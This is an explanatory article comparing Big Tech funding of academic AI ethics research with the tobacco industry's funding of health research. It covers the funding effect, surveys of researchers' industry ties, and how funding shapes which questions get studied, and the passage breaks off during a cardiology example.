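# Big Tech funding of academic AI ethics research and the comparison with tobacco

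## What tobacco companies did with research money

Large technology companies pay for much of the academic research on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people and societies. Can anyone trust research on a product when its maker funds the research?

Companies give universities and researchers money, and sometimes data and computing power. Universities use the money to build laboratories and create posts, researchers need it to hire students and run studies, and policymakers turn to those same researchers for expert advice. The money may be a grant for one project, a fellowship for a doctoral student, a salary for a professor who spends part of the week at the company, a consulting fee, the sponsorship of a conference, or a gift to a department with few conditions. Any of these can give a researcher a conflict of interest, which is a financial or personal interest that could bias the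 researcher's judgement. A scientist who takes a company's grant and then studies that company's product has a conflict even if her work is flawless.

"Big Tech" here means the large technology companies that build or sell AI and fund research on it. Critics often compare their funding of AI ethics research (work on bias, privacy, labour and accountability) with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) makes this comparison at length. Tobacco is also the best-documented case, because lawsuits forced tobacco companies to hand over their internal files.

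### The Frank Statement and the research committee

By the end of 1953, at least five epidemiological studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. *Reader's Digest*, then a leading source of medical information for the American public, had run an article called "Cancer by the Carton" in 1952, and demand for cigarettes fell for the first time since the Great Depression. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, people inside the companies accepted the studies' findings.

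The tobacco companies' chief executives took advice from John W. Hill, head of the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill persuaded them they would do better to support science than to shun it. PR Watch's *How Hill & Knowlton Pioneered Unsound Science* quotes the historian Allan Brandt, who explains that becoming a major sponsor of medical research would make the industry look like a participant in science, and that its call for more studies would imply the existing ones were inadequate. The sugar industry had already tried something similar, setting up a research foundation in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* documents that the tobacco companies' new research committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954.

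In 1954 tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers and reached an estimated 43 million readers. The company presidents who signed it accepted "an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility" and promised to cooperate with those who protected public health. As part of the same plan, the companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, whose stated job was to pay independent scientists to study tobacco and health. It became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

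In many respects the Council worked like any other science funder. It had a Scientific Advisory Board of well-respected researchers, and it gave grants to investigators at universities across the United States and abroad. By 1986 it had spent more than $130 million, which had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. When the US government later took the tobacco companies to court, Harmon McAllister, the Council's last scientific director, defended it under oath. In *Joint Defendants’ Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, he testified that the board rated each application, that he chose grants on the board's advice, and that he had never worked for a tobacco company. Robert Hockett, who had been at the Council since 1954, helped train him when he arrived in 1983.

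The procedure McAllister describes could have served a much less flattering purpose. In *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Bero concludes from internal papers of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson that the companies formed the committee for public relations, to convince people that nobody had proved smoking dangerous. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that the Council funded much good research. But most of its money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and those who controlled the funds, usually lawyers, rejected proposals that treated smoking as dangerous or nicotine as addictive.

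The companies still gained a good deal from funding sound research that had little to do with cigarettes. It helped them delay regulation, because they could point to the research they were funding while saying that the evidence was not yet conclusive. Bero points out that controversy over evidence tends to slow regulation. The funding also helped their reputation. One of the criteria Philip Morris's scientific affairs programme used to assess applications was whether the research would enhance the company's credibility. This reputation was also useful in court. At a liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the Council had supported.

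Ernest Pepples, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, described several of these uses in a 1978 memo to his chairman. He wrote that the Council had begun as a public relations effort and that its research had also "discharged a legal responsibility". Other projects helped the industry find scientists and doctors who might testify for it in lawsuits or before legislators. The industry could get at least the public relations benefit even if all the research was accurate.

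### Lawyers and special projects

The projects that Pepples had in mind were handled separately from the Council's other research. From 1966 the industry's lawyers made many of the Council's funding decisions directly, and some projects did not go to the Scientific Advisory Board for review. Between 1972 and 1991 the Council awarded at least $14.6 million for what it called special projects. Lawyers selected them, and Bero reports that they also helped design the research and disseminate the results. The figures for special projects and for total spending cover different years, but special projects probably received about a tenth of the money. The rest of the spending gave the Council a good reputation, which also benefited the special projects.

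The law firms Covington & Burling and Jacob & Medinger, which both represented tobacco companies, also paid for literature reviews on subjects from addiction to how particles lodge in the lung. They funded work on other possible causes of the diseases that smokers get, such as inherited susceptibility, stress and low-protein diets. Abdalla and Abdalla report that industry-funded researchers even examined pet birds as a cause of lung cancer. An accurate study of stress and illness can still help a cigarette maker, because it gives the defence another cause to present to a jury.

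Judges later took a similar view of the special projects. The US District Court for the Eastern District of New York (1997), ruling on whether plaintiffs could see 305 documents about them, repeated an earlier description of the projects as chosen to further "the economic interests of the tobacco industry". In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the government's case against the companies, Judge Kessler (2006) discussed the projects under a heading about joint research that the companies' executives and lawyers directed.

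The companies also used lawyers to try to shield their research from opponents in lawsuits, who cannot normally obtain privileged communications between a client and a lawyer. Lawyers at Brown & Williamson developed ways of screening scientific reports from affiliated companies for this reason. In 1986 the firm's corporate counsel, J. K. Wells, went further and advised that the affiliated company British American Tobacco should get good lawyers and stop producing information in Canada, Germany, Brazil and elsewhere that could help plaintiffs.

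### Passive smoking and Project Whitecoat

In the 1970s and 1980s the argument moved to passive smoking, the breathing of other people's smoke. This posed a different commercial threat, since evidence of harm to bystanders could justify bans on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and aircraft. In 1978 a polling firm, the Roper Organization, told the industry's trade association that the long-run remedy was to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that passive smoking did no harm. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published an influential study that associated passive smoking with lung cancer.

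Philip Morris responded with an international plan, presented to other companies at a meeting in London in February 1988. Under the plan, a national coordinating scientist and American lawyers would organise a team of scientists in each key country to review the literature or do research "to keep the controversy alive". The European part of this effort was called Project Whitecoat. *A Good Personal Scientific Relationship*, a study of Philip Morris's dealings with a research institute in Bangkok, puts "independent" in quotation marks when describing these experts.

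For the Asian branch of their consultant program, tobacco companies recruited people in Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines and paid them through Covington & Burling. According to *A Systematic Review of Tobacco Industry Tactics in Southeast Asia*, the consultants attended at least 34 conferences between 1988 and 1990. The companies also encouraged them to seek research assignments from government bodies to make the group more credible. A director at the Philippine Ministry of Health was among the researchers in the region who took industry money.

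Conferences were useful to tobacco companies because their proceedings look like journal articles but seldom go through the same checks. Bero and colleagues examined 11 published symposia on passive smoking from 1965 to 1993. None was peer-reviewed, and the industry or its affiliates had sponsored six. In these symposia, 46% of the articles agreed with the industry that tobacco smoke was not harmful, compared with 20% of a random sample of journal articles on passive smoking. Industry representatives then cited the proceedings to regulators. When the US Environmental Protection Agency asked for comments on its draft assessment of passive smoking, 69 of the 107 submissions called the conclusions invalid, and 49 of those 69 came from people with industry ties.

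In 1988 three American companies also founded the Center for Indoor Air Research, which, like the Council, funded research on two tracks. Between 1989 and 1993 the Center spent $11.2 million on projects that a scientific board had reviewed, and 70% of those projects concerned indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. It spent another $4.0 million on projects that its own board of tobacco executives had approved. Almost two-thirds of these concerned passive smoking, but most of those measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its effects on health. Six of the Center's investigators testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position. One of the Center's studies reported that good ventilation could keep air clean despite moderate smoking, but a congressional subcommittee found that data in the study had been altered and fabricated.

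### How the files became public

Almost none of this was public at the time. Whistleblowers began to circulate company papers in the mid-1990s, and in 1995 Bero and colleagues were among the first academics to publish research on them. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, tobacco control began treating the industry as an interested party rather than a partner when that first research appeared. In 1998 the companies settled a suit by Minnesota and then reached the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states. The two settlements put millions of documents into public archives. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that the Master Settlement Agreement also dissolved the Council, the Center for Indoor Air Research and the industry's trade association.

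Judge Gladys Kessler decided the federal government's case, brought under a law written against organised crime, in 2006. She heard 84 witnesses in person, read the written testimony of 162 and relied on some 14,000 documents. She found that the manufacturers had conspired for decades with the Council and the trade association to deceive the public about smoking, and she barred the companies from re-creating the dissolved bodies in form or function. An appeals court upheld her findings on liability in 2009, according to JURIST's *DC Circuit affirms Phillip Morris case giving major victory for plaintiffs* (2009).

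Philip Morris started a new external research programme in 2000. Three of the six members of its advisory board had previous ties to the Center for Indoor Air Research. In 2017, the company's former international arm launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. Researchers and organisations paid by the foundation, including journal editors and peer reviewers, failed to disclose the link, according to the University of Bath's *Big tobacco big conflict of interest*.

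### The funding effect

The files show what the companies intended, but whether sponsored research in general comes out differently is a statistical question. Researchers have found that it reaches conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than independent research does, a pattern they call the funding effect.

The best evidence from tobacco is a 1998 study by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero of 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking, published between 1980 and 1995. They found the articles by searching two medical databases and a collection of symposium proceedings. Reviews were a good choice because their authors all had much the same literature to draw on. Barnes and Bero scored each review's quality and recorded its conclusion, its publication date, the diseases it covered, whether it was peer reviewed and whether its authors had ties to the tobacco industry.

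Of the 106 reviews, 39 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. These included 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with industry ties (94%) and 10 of the 75 by other authors (13%). In a regression that included all the recorded factors, only industry ties were associated with the conclusion (odds ratio 88.4, 95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

The BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that industry-affiliated reviews were 88 times more likely to find no harm, but 88 is a ratio of odds. The odds of a "no harm" verdict were 29 to 2 for affiliated reviews and 10 to 65 for the others, so the percentages, 94% and 13%, differ by a factor of about seven. The confidence interval is wide because only two affiliated reviews reached a different verdict, but even its lower end describes a very strong association. The finding that quality made no difference is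 less certain, because the interval for quality ran from below 0.1 to 67.5 and a study of this size could have missed a large effect. Readers at the time could seldom have compared the two groups themselves, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had paid for them.

Drug research shows the same pattern on a larger scale and in a milder form. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises a review by Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The review pooled 48 papers comparing studies by sponsor and found that industry-sponsored studies reported better results, fewer harms and more favourable conclusions. Cochrane's 2017 update, with 75 papers that compared more than 8,000 trials, came to similar results, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

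### Why the association does not reveal the mechanism

Barnes and Bero's figures could have several explanations. The companies may have looked for scientists who already doubted the evidence and paid them to write more. The Los Angeles Times' *Trial Focuses on History of Smoking-Cancer Link* reported that Brandt, testifying for the government in 2004, acknowledged that some prominent researchers still hesitated to blame smoking for cancer even after 1959. Sincere sceptics would have reached the same conclusions without a grant. Alternatively, the payment may have swayed otherwise neutral authors, lawyers may have edited the text, or reviews with unwelcome conclusions may never have reached a journal. A more innocent possibility, in drug trials, is that companies prefer to test products they have good reason to think will work. A count of conclusions by sponsor would look much the same in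 all these cases.

Bero notes that studies across medicine have found no consistent link between industry sponsorship and poor methodological quality. She looks for the source of bias in how researchers frame the question, how they carry out the study and whether anyone publishes the result. A quality checklist will miss most of that. For example, a trial can be properly randomised and blinded and still compare a new drug with a weak rival.

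Philip Morris bought INBIFO, a German laboratory, in 1970, and company executives decided which of its results to release. They withheld studies suggesting that the smoke from a cigarette's burning tip is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The laboratory did publish a study that associated lung cancer with green tea. The Center for Indoor Air Research paid for measurements of smoke in buildings, and the tobacco industry's trade association chose the buildings.

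Hirayama's critics argued that some of the wives he had counted as non-smokers really smoked, so he had blamed their husbands' cigarettes for cancers caused by their own. Tobacco companies paid for a Japanese study to support this argument. Covington & Burling managed the study and an industry scientist supervised it, but when the results appeared in 1995, the only named author was an industry consultant. The article acknowledged money from several tobacco companies but did not say who had run the project. E. Yano, one of the original Japanese investigators, had not known about the publication. He still had the data, and reported that the article had left out the part that did not support the critics' argument, and the conclusion changed when that part was included.

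Outside tobacco, researchers can usually show only that a sponsor had the opportunity to influence research. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) compared published articles with the original protocols for 69 industry-sponsored trials that *The Lancet* printed in 2008 and 2009. Academic authors entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part in only one of the 69 trials. Sponsors therefore had a great deal of access to the data, but the study does not show what they did with it. Abdalla and Abdalla face the same limit with technology companies, because no court has opened those companies' files as courts did with tobacco. For that reason, they do not claim that Big Tech tries to influence academics. They argue that the money can distort research whatever the companies intend.

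## How many AI researchers have industry money or ties

Nobody keeps a register of AI researchers who have taken company money, so estimates have to be drawn from CVs, acknowledgements in papers and the affiliations that authors list. Published figures range from 9% to 97%, mostly because they measure different things. Some are based on company grants for particular papers, and others on any payment from a technology company during a researcher's career.

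### Four computer science departments

Abdalla and Abdalla released the best-known figures in 2020 and published them in 2021. They examined the computer science departments of four leading research universities: MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. From the departments' web pages, they listed 267 professors with tenure-track research posts, excluding those who had retired.

They also chose which companies to count as Big Tech, through discussions and a vote with non-authors. The list, which predates Anthropic, included Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Intel, IBM, Huawei, Samsung, Uber, Alibaba, Element AI and OpenAI. They left off Sony, Oracle, Cisco, Adobe and Netflix, among others. They deliberately kept the list short, since adding companies could only raise the counts.

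Abdalla and Abdalla checked whether each professor had ever won a grant or award from one of these companies, had any part of their doctoral or postdoctoral training paid for by one, or worked for one, even as an intern, consultant or visiting researcher. They used CVs and personal websites, and recorded "unknown" where these gave too little information. They treated a published CV as complete, so a professor who had left a company grant off it counted as a "no".

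Forty-nine of the professors counted as working on AI ethics because they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social impact of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. This low bar would include a machine learning theorist who once wrote a paper on fairness. Only professors with a post in computer science were counted, which excluded other philosophers and lawyers even if they worked on nothing but AI ethics.

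| Group | Professors | Directly funded, among those with known funding | Any financial tie, among those with known ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

Other writers usually quote the 58% and 97% figures for ethics faculty. Both leave out the 16 professors whose answer was "unknown", about a third of the group. The directly funded share would be 39% (19 of 49) if none of the 16 had ever received company funding, and 71% (35 of 49) if all of them had. By the same arithmetic, the share with any financial tie would be between 65% and 98%.

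The percentages for known cases may be too high, because a "yes" took less evidence than a "no". One line about a Google award was enough to count a professor as a "yes", however little else the website included. A "no" required a record complete enough to rule out every grant and, on the wider measure, every fellowship, internship and consulting job too. For example, the nine ethics professors at MIT included two "yes", two "no" and five unknown cases for direct funding, but two "yes", no "no" and seven unknown cases for any financial tie. The share among known cases rose from 50% to 100%, although the number of "yes" cases stayed the same. Omissions from CVs have the opposite effect, and these data don't show which error is larger. The safest statement is that at least 39% of the ethics professors had received company funding and at least 65% had some financial tie.

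AI professors as a whole received direct funding at the same 58% rate as the ethics professors, so the data give no evidence that companies singled out ethicists. If all 49 ethics professors also worked on AI, 29 of the remaining 50 AI professors would have received funding, which is also 58%. The larger difference is between AI and the rest of computer science, where 29 of 66 professors with known funding (44%) had received company money. The companies were evidently paying for AI research, and some of the people they paid also wrote about ethics. For example, a professor may have won an award for work on computer vision years before publishing anything on fairness.

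On the wider measure, 97% of ethics faculty had a tie, compared with 88% of AI faculty. That is 32 of the 33 ethics professors, and at the AI rate it would have been about 29. A difference of three people is too small to support a conclusion in data with this many unknowns.

The table of financial ties among AI faculty also contains an error. Its rows for the four universities add up to 61 professors with a tie, but its total row lists 75. The Stanford and Berkeley rows are identical to those in the table for ethics faculty, so somebody probably copied them from there by mistake. The 88% is probably still sound, because the total row adds up to 135, which matches the number of AI professors in the funding data. The error does not affect the figures for ethics faculty.

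### What a tie means in these data

Abdalla and Abdalla counted ties over a whole career and did not record amounts of money, so a summer internship during a doctorate counts as much as a large grant that pays for a laboratory today. They write that a majority of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", but their data show only that 19 professors had received some at some point. By the same test, Mohamed Abdalla would count as having industry ties, since he once interned at Google. He also received part of his funding from Toronto's Vector Institute, which gets about a third of its money from industry.

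His own case shows that a tie does not determine what a researcher will conclude. The study has no data on researchers' conclusions, so unlike Barnes and Bero's work on passive smoking, it cannot test for a funding effect. Its figures show only how many professors could be subject to one.

In "The Grey Hoodie Project," Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla do not accuse individual researchers. They consider most academics well-intentioned and do not expect the source of a doctoral fellowship to consciously bias a professor ten years later. They worry that people who spend years around a company's view of ethics will absorb some of it. The computer scientist Rediet Abebe, who said she would refuse Google's money herself, made a related point at a conference in December 2020, VentureBeat reported. She said a single person might manage to keep funding separate from research, but "in aggregate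 there's going to be an influence" if many people take money from the same source. On that view, the share of a field with industry ties matters even if nobody can identify a specific paper that was compromised.

Google told *Wired* in 2020 that its collaborations with academic institutions were "not driven by policy influence in any way", a statement that Abdalla and Abdalla quote. A former employee of Google's policy and public relations department publicly disputed this and described having used a professor to influence policy. Both statements are about Google's motives, so neither changes the counts of researchers with industry money or ties.

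### Opinion pieces in Nature and Science

For the second part of the study, Abdalla and Abdalla searched *Nature* and *Science* for commentary and perspective pieces published after 2015 that paired "machine learning" with "fairness", "bias", "ethics", "racist" or "disparity". They found 68 and removed those by the journals' own journalists, which left 51. Seventeen of the 51 dealt with AI and its effects on society. Ten of those 17, or 59%, had at least one author who had been financially involved with a Big Tech company at some point.

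The finding is of interest because these pieces reach policymakers and scientists in other fields, but it covers only 17 of them. Two more or two fewer pieces with a tied author would have moved the result to 71% or 47%. A count of papers with at least one tied author also rises with the number of authors per paper, since each extra author is another chance of a tie.

Later papers have repeated both results in stronger forms. *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) cites the study for the claim that "a large majority" of AI ethics faculty at top American departments have received Big Tech funding. The figure was 58% of those with known funding, and one of the four universities is Canadian. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) describes the 59% as a share of papers in "top AI journals", but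 it is a share of 17 opinion pieces in two general science journals.

Another limit of the sample, which Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge, is that all four departments are at elite universities, where computing power and funding are concentrated. The percentages therefore do not apply to academics in general.

### Company money and company authors in AI papers

The available counts for AI research as a whole cover papers rather than people. For 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, Gnewuch and Ruas used a publications database to identify the funders that authors had named, mostly in their acknowledgements. The share of papers with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded about 51% of the papers, roughly five times the companies' share.

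The method misses a good deal of industry support, so industry may be a larger patron of AI research than these figures suggest. A Google employee who writes a paper at work, for example, has no grant to acknowledge, and Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a lower bound. However, they counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, not only technology giants, which is a broader group than the study's title suggests.

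Counts of authors' affiliations give much higher figures. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. At least one author had a company affiliation on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. Only 2.7% of all the papers came entirely from company authors, so about nine in ten of the papers with a company affiliation also listed an academic one. Bosten and Kleinberg define every company affiliation as a conflict of interest and take no position on whether it does harm.

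The share of papers with industry authors has grown quickly at two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP. *The Elephant in the Room* (2023) reports that authors from the 100 largest technology companies were on 5% of ACL papers in 2013–2015 and 20% in 2019–2021. At EMNLP, the share rose from 3% to about a quarter. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) reports 44% for a random sample of 100 EMNLP papers from 2022. Some of that last increase comes from a broader definition, which included authors from any for-profit employer. The small sample also leaves a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

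The highest figure comes from Birhane and colleagues, who read top-cited papers from leading machine learning conferences and found corporate ties, through authors or funding, in nearly 80% of those from 2018–19, according to Princeton CITP's *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* Choosing papers by citations raises the industry share, because company-funded papers are more likely to be highly cited. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of them became highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

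| Source | Papers | What counted as industry | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Ten AI conferences, 2022 | Company funding named by the authors | 9% |
| *The Elephant in the Room* | EMNLP, 2019–2021 | An author at one of the 100 largest technology companies | About 25% |
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language processing, 2000–2024 | An author at any company | 28% |
| *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* | 100 EMNLP papers, 2022 | An author at any for-profit employer | 44% |
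| Birhane and colleagues, in Princeton CITP | Top-cited machine learning papers, 2018–19 | A company author or company funding | Nearly 80% |

Most of these papers are technical. A researcher who builds a translation system with a colleague at Microsoft has only a mild conflict of interest, because they are not assessing whether Microsoft's products harm anyone. The figures matter for AI ethics mainly because ethics researchers often come from the same departments and publish with the same people.

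The executive committee of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), the field's main specialist conference, commissioned a review of the conference's sponsorship. In *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review*, Barocas and Hildebrandt (2023) reported that two of the six members of the executive committee had ties to companies that often sponsor conferences, as did 18 of the 72 members of the steering committee. These counts appear to rest on the employers that members listed, among them Google, Microsoft and Sony. Counting ties over a member's whole career, as Abdalla and Abdalla did, would probably have produced higher numbers. That test would be harder to apply to people who publish at the conference. Young and colleagues recount that in 2021 a group of FAccT participants complained that the conference did not require authors to disclose their funding.

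### Social media research

The most careful recent measurement of undisclosed industry ties covers social media research, not AI ethics. Its percentages apply only to that field, but it is still useful here because Google, Meta and Microsoft fund both fields, and academics in both study products whose data and inner workings belong to the companies.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, collected 295 articles about social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. For each author, they looked for three kinds of ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn): funding, employment, and papers written with company employees. They used a public database of publications and the companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, and checked every funding and employment tie by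 hand against other sources.

The team improved on the earlier study by counting only recent connections. Journals ask authors to declare interests from a fixed period before publication, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*. The team counted a tie as disclosable if it fell within the journal's own period, so an internship during a doctorate many years earlier would not count.

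A reader could have found some link to industry in 20% of the 295 articles. Of all the articles, 8% had an author employed by a company, and 13% declared a competing interest. The other visible links were in places such as the funding statement. The team's own search found disclosable ties behind 49% of the articles (95% credible interval, 43% to 55%). The gap of 29 percentage points is the "nearly one-third" in the title of *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026), a notice about the study from UC Irvine, the university of one of its authors. Of the 227 articles whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a disclosable tie.

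Authors who don't disclose industry ties may not be hiding them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), by Bak-Coleman and others, describes authors who named an industry funder and declared no competing interests in the same article, which someone trying to conceal a grant would be unlikely to do. Bak-Coleman and others guess that researchers see these ties as irrelevant to their work. The 2026 study found no clear sign that disclosure had become more common over time.

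The most common tie was an earlier paper with a company employee, followed by funding. Few authors had worked for a company. Microsoft and Google employ many scientists who publish much as academics do, and a shared paper with one of them is a weaker tie than a grant that pays a doctoral student. The team also counted ties to any of the four companies, even if the article was about another company's platform, arguing that a study of a competitor's product affects a company too. Readers who disagree can treat the 49% as a count of connections rather than of compromised papers.

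The search also missed a lot of industry money. For journal editors, the team read CVs as well, which list grants that never appear in a paper or a company announcement. The public sources the team had used for authors showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The true share of articles is therefore likely to be above 49%, especially since unrestricted gifts, shares, board seats and consulting work often leave no public trace. It does not rise in proportion to the missing years, because many of them probably belong to people the team had already identified through another tie.

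Outsiders cannot check the individual cases because the team has not released its data or the core of its code, either of which would identify the researchers concerned. The team does list its own industry ties. Google and Meta had each paid for some members' accommodation at a conference, two members had given a paid talk at Amazon, and a centre to which two members belong has received money and computing credits from Microsoft.

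### Editors and reviewers

The interests of editors and reviewers can also affect what a journal publishes. An academic editor decides whether to send a paper out for review and whether to accept it, and reviewers advise on acceptance. Bak-Coleman and colleagues identified 80 academics who had edited 167 of the articles. Thirty-four per cent of these editors had a tie to one of the four companies, compared with 21% of the authors. Part of that difference may arise because the team read CVs for editors but not for authors. Editors who handled more social media papers were more likely to have a tie.

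Editors with industry ties recent enough to disclose handled 35% of the articles that had an academic editor, and none of the published articles mentioned those ties. Among the papers handled by editors with industry ties, 11%, or about six, were by the editor's current or recent co-authors. The team found no such case among editors without industry ties.

Reviewers are harder to study because journals rarely name them. The team found 82 reviewers, across 49 of the articles, who had agreed to be named, and about 30% of them had a disclosable tie. The team then used that rate to estimate how many articles had a tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. Of the 295 articles, 194 had a tie through an author or editor. Assuming two anonymous reviewers for each of the others, the team estimated that 80% of all the articles had a tie.

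The 80% figure is the most quotable in the study but also the least reliable. It depends on the assumption that reviewers who volunteered their names are typical of those who did not. It also combines very different situations, since an article by wholly independent authors counts towards the 80% if one of its reviewers once wrote a paper with someone at Google. The 49% figure for authors is much more reliable.

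### Who has the ties, and what they study

Half of the articles had at least one author with industry ties, but only about a fifth of all authors had such ties. Meta had ties to 14% of all authors, Google to 8%, Microsoft to 6% and X to 1%. Some authors had ties to more than one company.

To measure how unevenly companies spread their support, the team counted "company-years". An author who received money from Meta or worked with its staff in each of three years has three company-years, and one who did so with both Meta and Google has six. The average was 1.27 and the maximum was 33. The top tenth of authors held 79% of the total, or about ten company-years each. The team also reports a Gini coefficient of 0.919, on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. The coefficient is high largely because the large majority of authors had no detected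 tie. If a fifth of the authors had shared the support equally, it would still be about 0.8. The top tenth's average of ten company-years is more informative, because it suggests long relationships with a fairly small group.

That group includes many of the field's most prominent people. Researchers who published three or more of the 295 articles were likely to have a disclosable tie, and nearly all who published six or more had one. An editor looking for an experienced reviewer with no ties to the companies would have few to choose from. The pattern does not show that company support caused these researchers' success. Companies may prefer to work with scientists who are already well known, and scientists who publish more have more co-authors, any of whom might work at Google.

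Articles with industry ties also got about twice as much attention on average. Other scientists cited them more, and so did policy documents, news reports, Wikipedia and social media users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not know why. Company data may make studies more interesting, company press offices may promote them, or companies may choose scientists whose work would have attracted attention anyway.

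The share of articles with industry ties varied by subject, which is the result most relevant to the comparison with tobacco. The team grouped the articles into five clusters by the literature they cited. The share was about as expected from the overall 49% for mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. It was higher for misinformation sharing, where many of the studies are experiments on why people pass on false headlines, and lower for platform dynamics, the cluster most likely to reveal harm caused by the platforms themselves.

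The cluster on misinformation sharing had nearly twice as many articles as the one on platform dynamics, so it received more public attention in total. That would suit a company that wanted people to blame users rather than algorithms. But scientists cited the individual articles on misinformation sharing only half as often. The popularity of misinformation research therefore cannot explain why articles with industry ties get more citations overall.

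The team compared broad topics and did not test whether authors with company ties and independent authors reach different conclusions about the same question. They also could not tell whether company ties change what scientists study or whether companies support scientists whose work already suited the companies. Following the same people over time could show which is happening, and Bosten and Kleinberg propose doing this for language research by comparing what authors published before and after they joined a company.

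## How funding and access decide which questions are studied

A company can change what a field finds without changing any scientist's mind, by funding scientists whose work already suits it. Researchers in any field choose different topics and methods, usually for reasons unrelated to money. Those who receive the company's grants use the money to hire students, run more studies and publish more papers, and their students learn their methods and later train others. After some years, the literature contains more of the work the company prefers, although nobody has falsified anything or followed instructions.

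### A worked example

Suppose 100 researchers study whether a product harms people, and each publishes one paper. Fifty use a method that finds harm 80% of the time, and fifty use a method that finds it 20% of the time. The first group reports harm in 40 papers and the second in 10, so half of the 100 papers report harm. The product's maker then gives grants to the second group, which triples its output to 150 papers, 30 of which report harm. Now 70 of the 200 papers, or 35%, report harm, even though every researcher finds harm at the same rate as before.

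Training new researchers makes the change last. If the next 100 researchers adopt the two methods in proportion to the number of papers that used each, 25 will use the first and 75 the second. The share of papers reporting harm will then stay at 35% even if the company stops paying. If the company keeps tripling the second group's output, the share will fall to 26%, and over further generations of researchers it will approach 20%, the rate among papers that use the second method.

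The example doesn't show which method is right. If the second is more accurate, the grants have improved the literature. The grants do mislead readers who only count papers. Readers can avoid this by sorting the papers by method, because they would still see rates of 80% and 20% and would know that the disagreement is about methods.

Sorting papers does not help when the sponsor selects topics, because papers on the topics it passed over were never written. Coca-Cola, for example, has funded research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* calls this "industrial distraction", meaning sound work on a real cause that draws attention away from the sponsor's product. It also applies the term to company-backed research on how users spread misinformation, which is consistent with the imbalance of topics among social media papers with industry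 ties.

### Heart drugs and industrial selection

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, by the philosophers Holman and Bruner (2017), takes its main example from cardiology. Irregular heartbeats, or arrhythmias, set off most heart attacks, so many doctors expected drugs that suppressed arrhythmias to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse, and his group judged a drug by whether patients survived. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle judged it by whether it suppressed arrhythmias, a test that took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

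Drug companies chose to work with Morganroth and Winkle, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate such drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, companies cancelled his contracts. Researchers who kept the companies' favour published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA advisory panels. Suppressing arrhythmias became the usual test of a drug, even among researchers without company money. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

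Morganroth had held the same views before companies began to pay him. He had a conflict of interest, but Holman and Bruner argue that the companies hired him because of his views and had no need to change them. The money could still have influenced researchers without their noticing. To rule this out, Holman and Bruner built a computer model in which funding cannot affect anyone's judgement.

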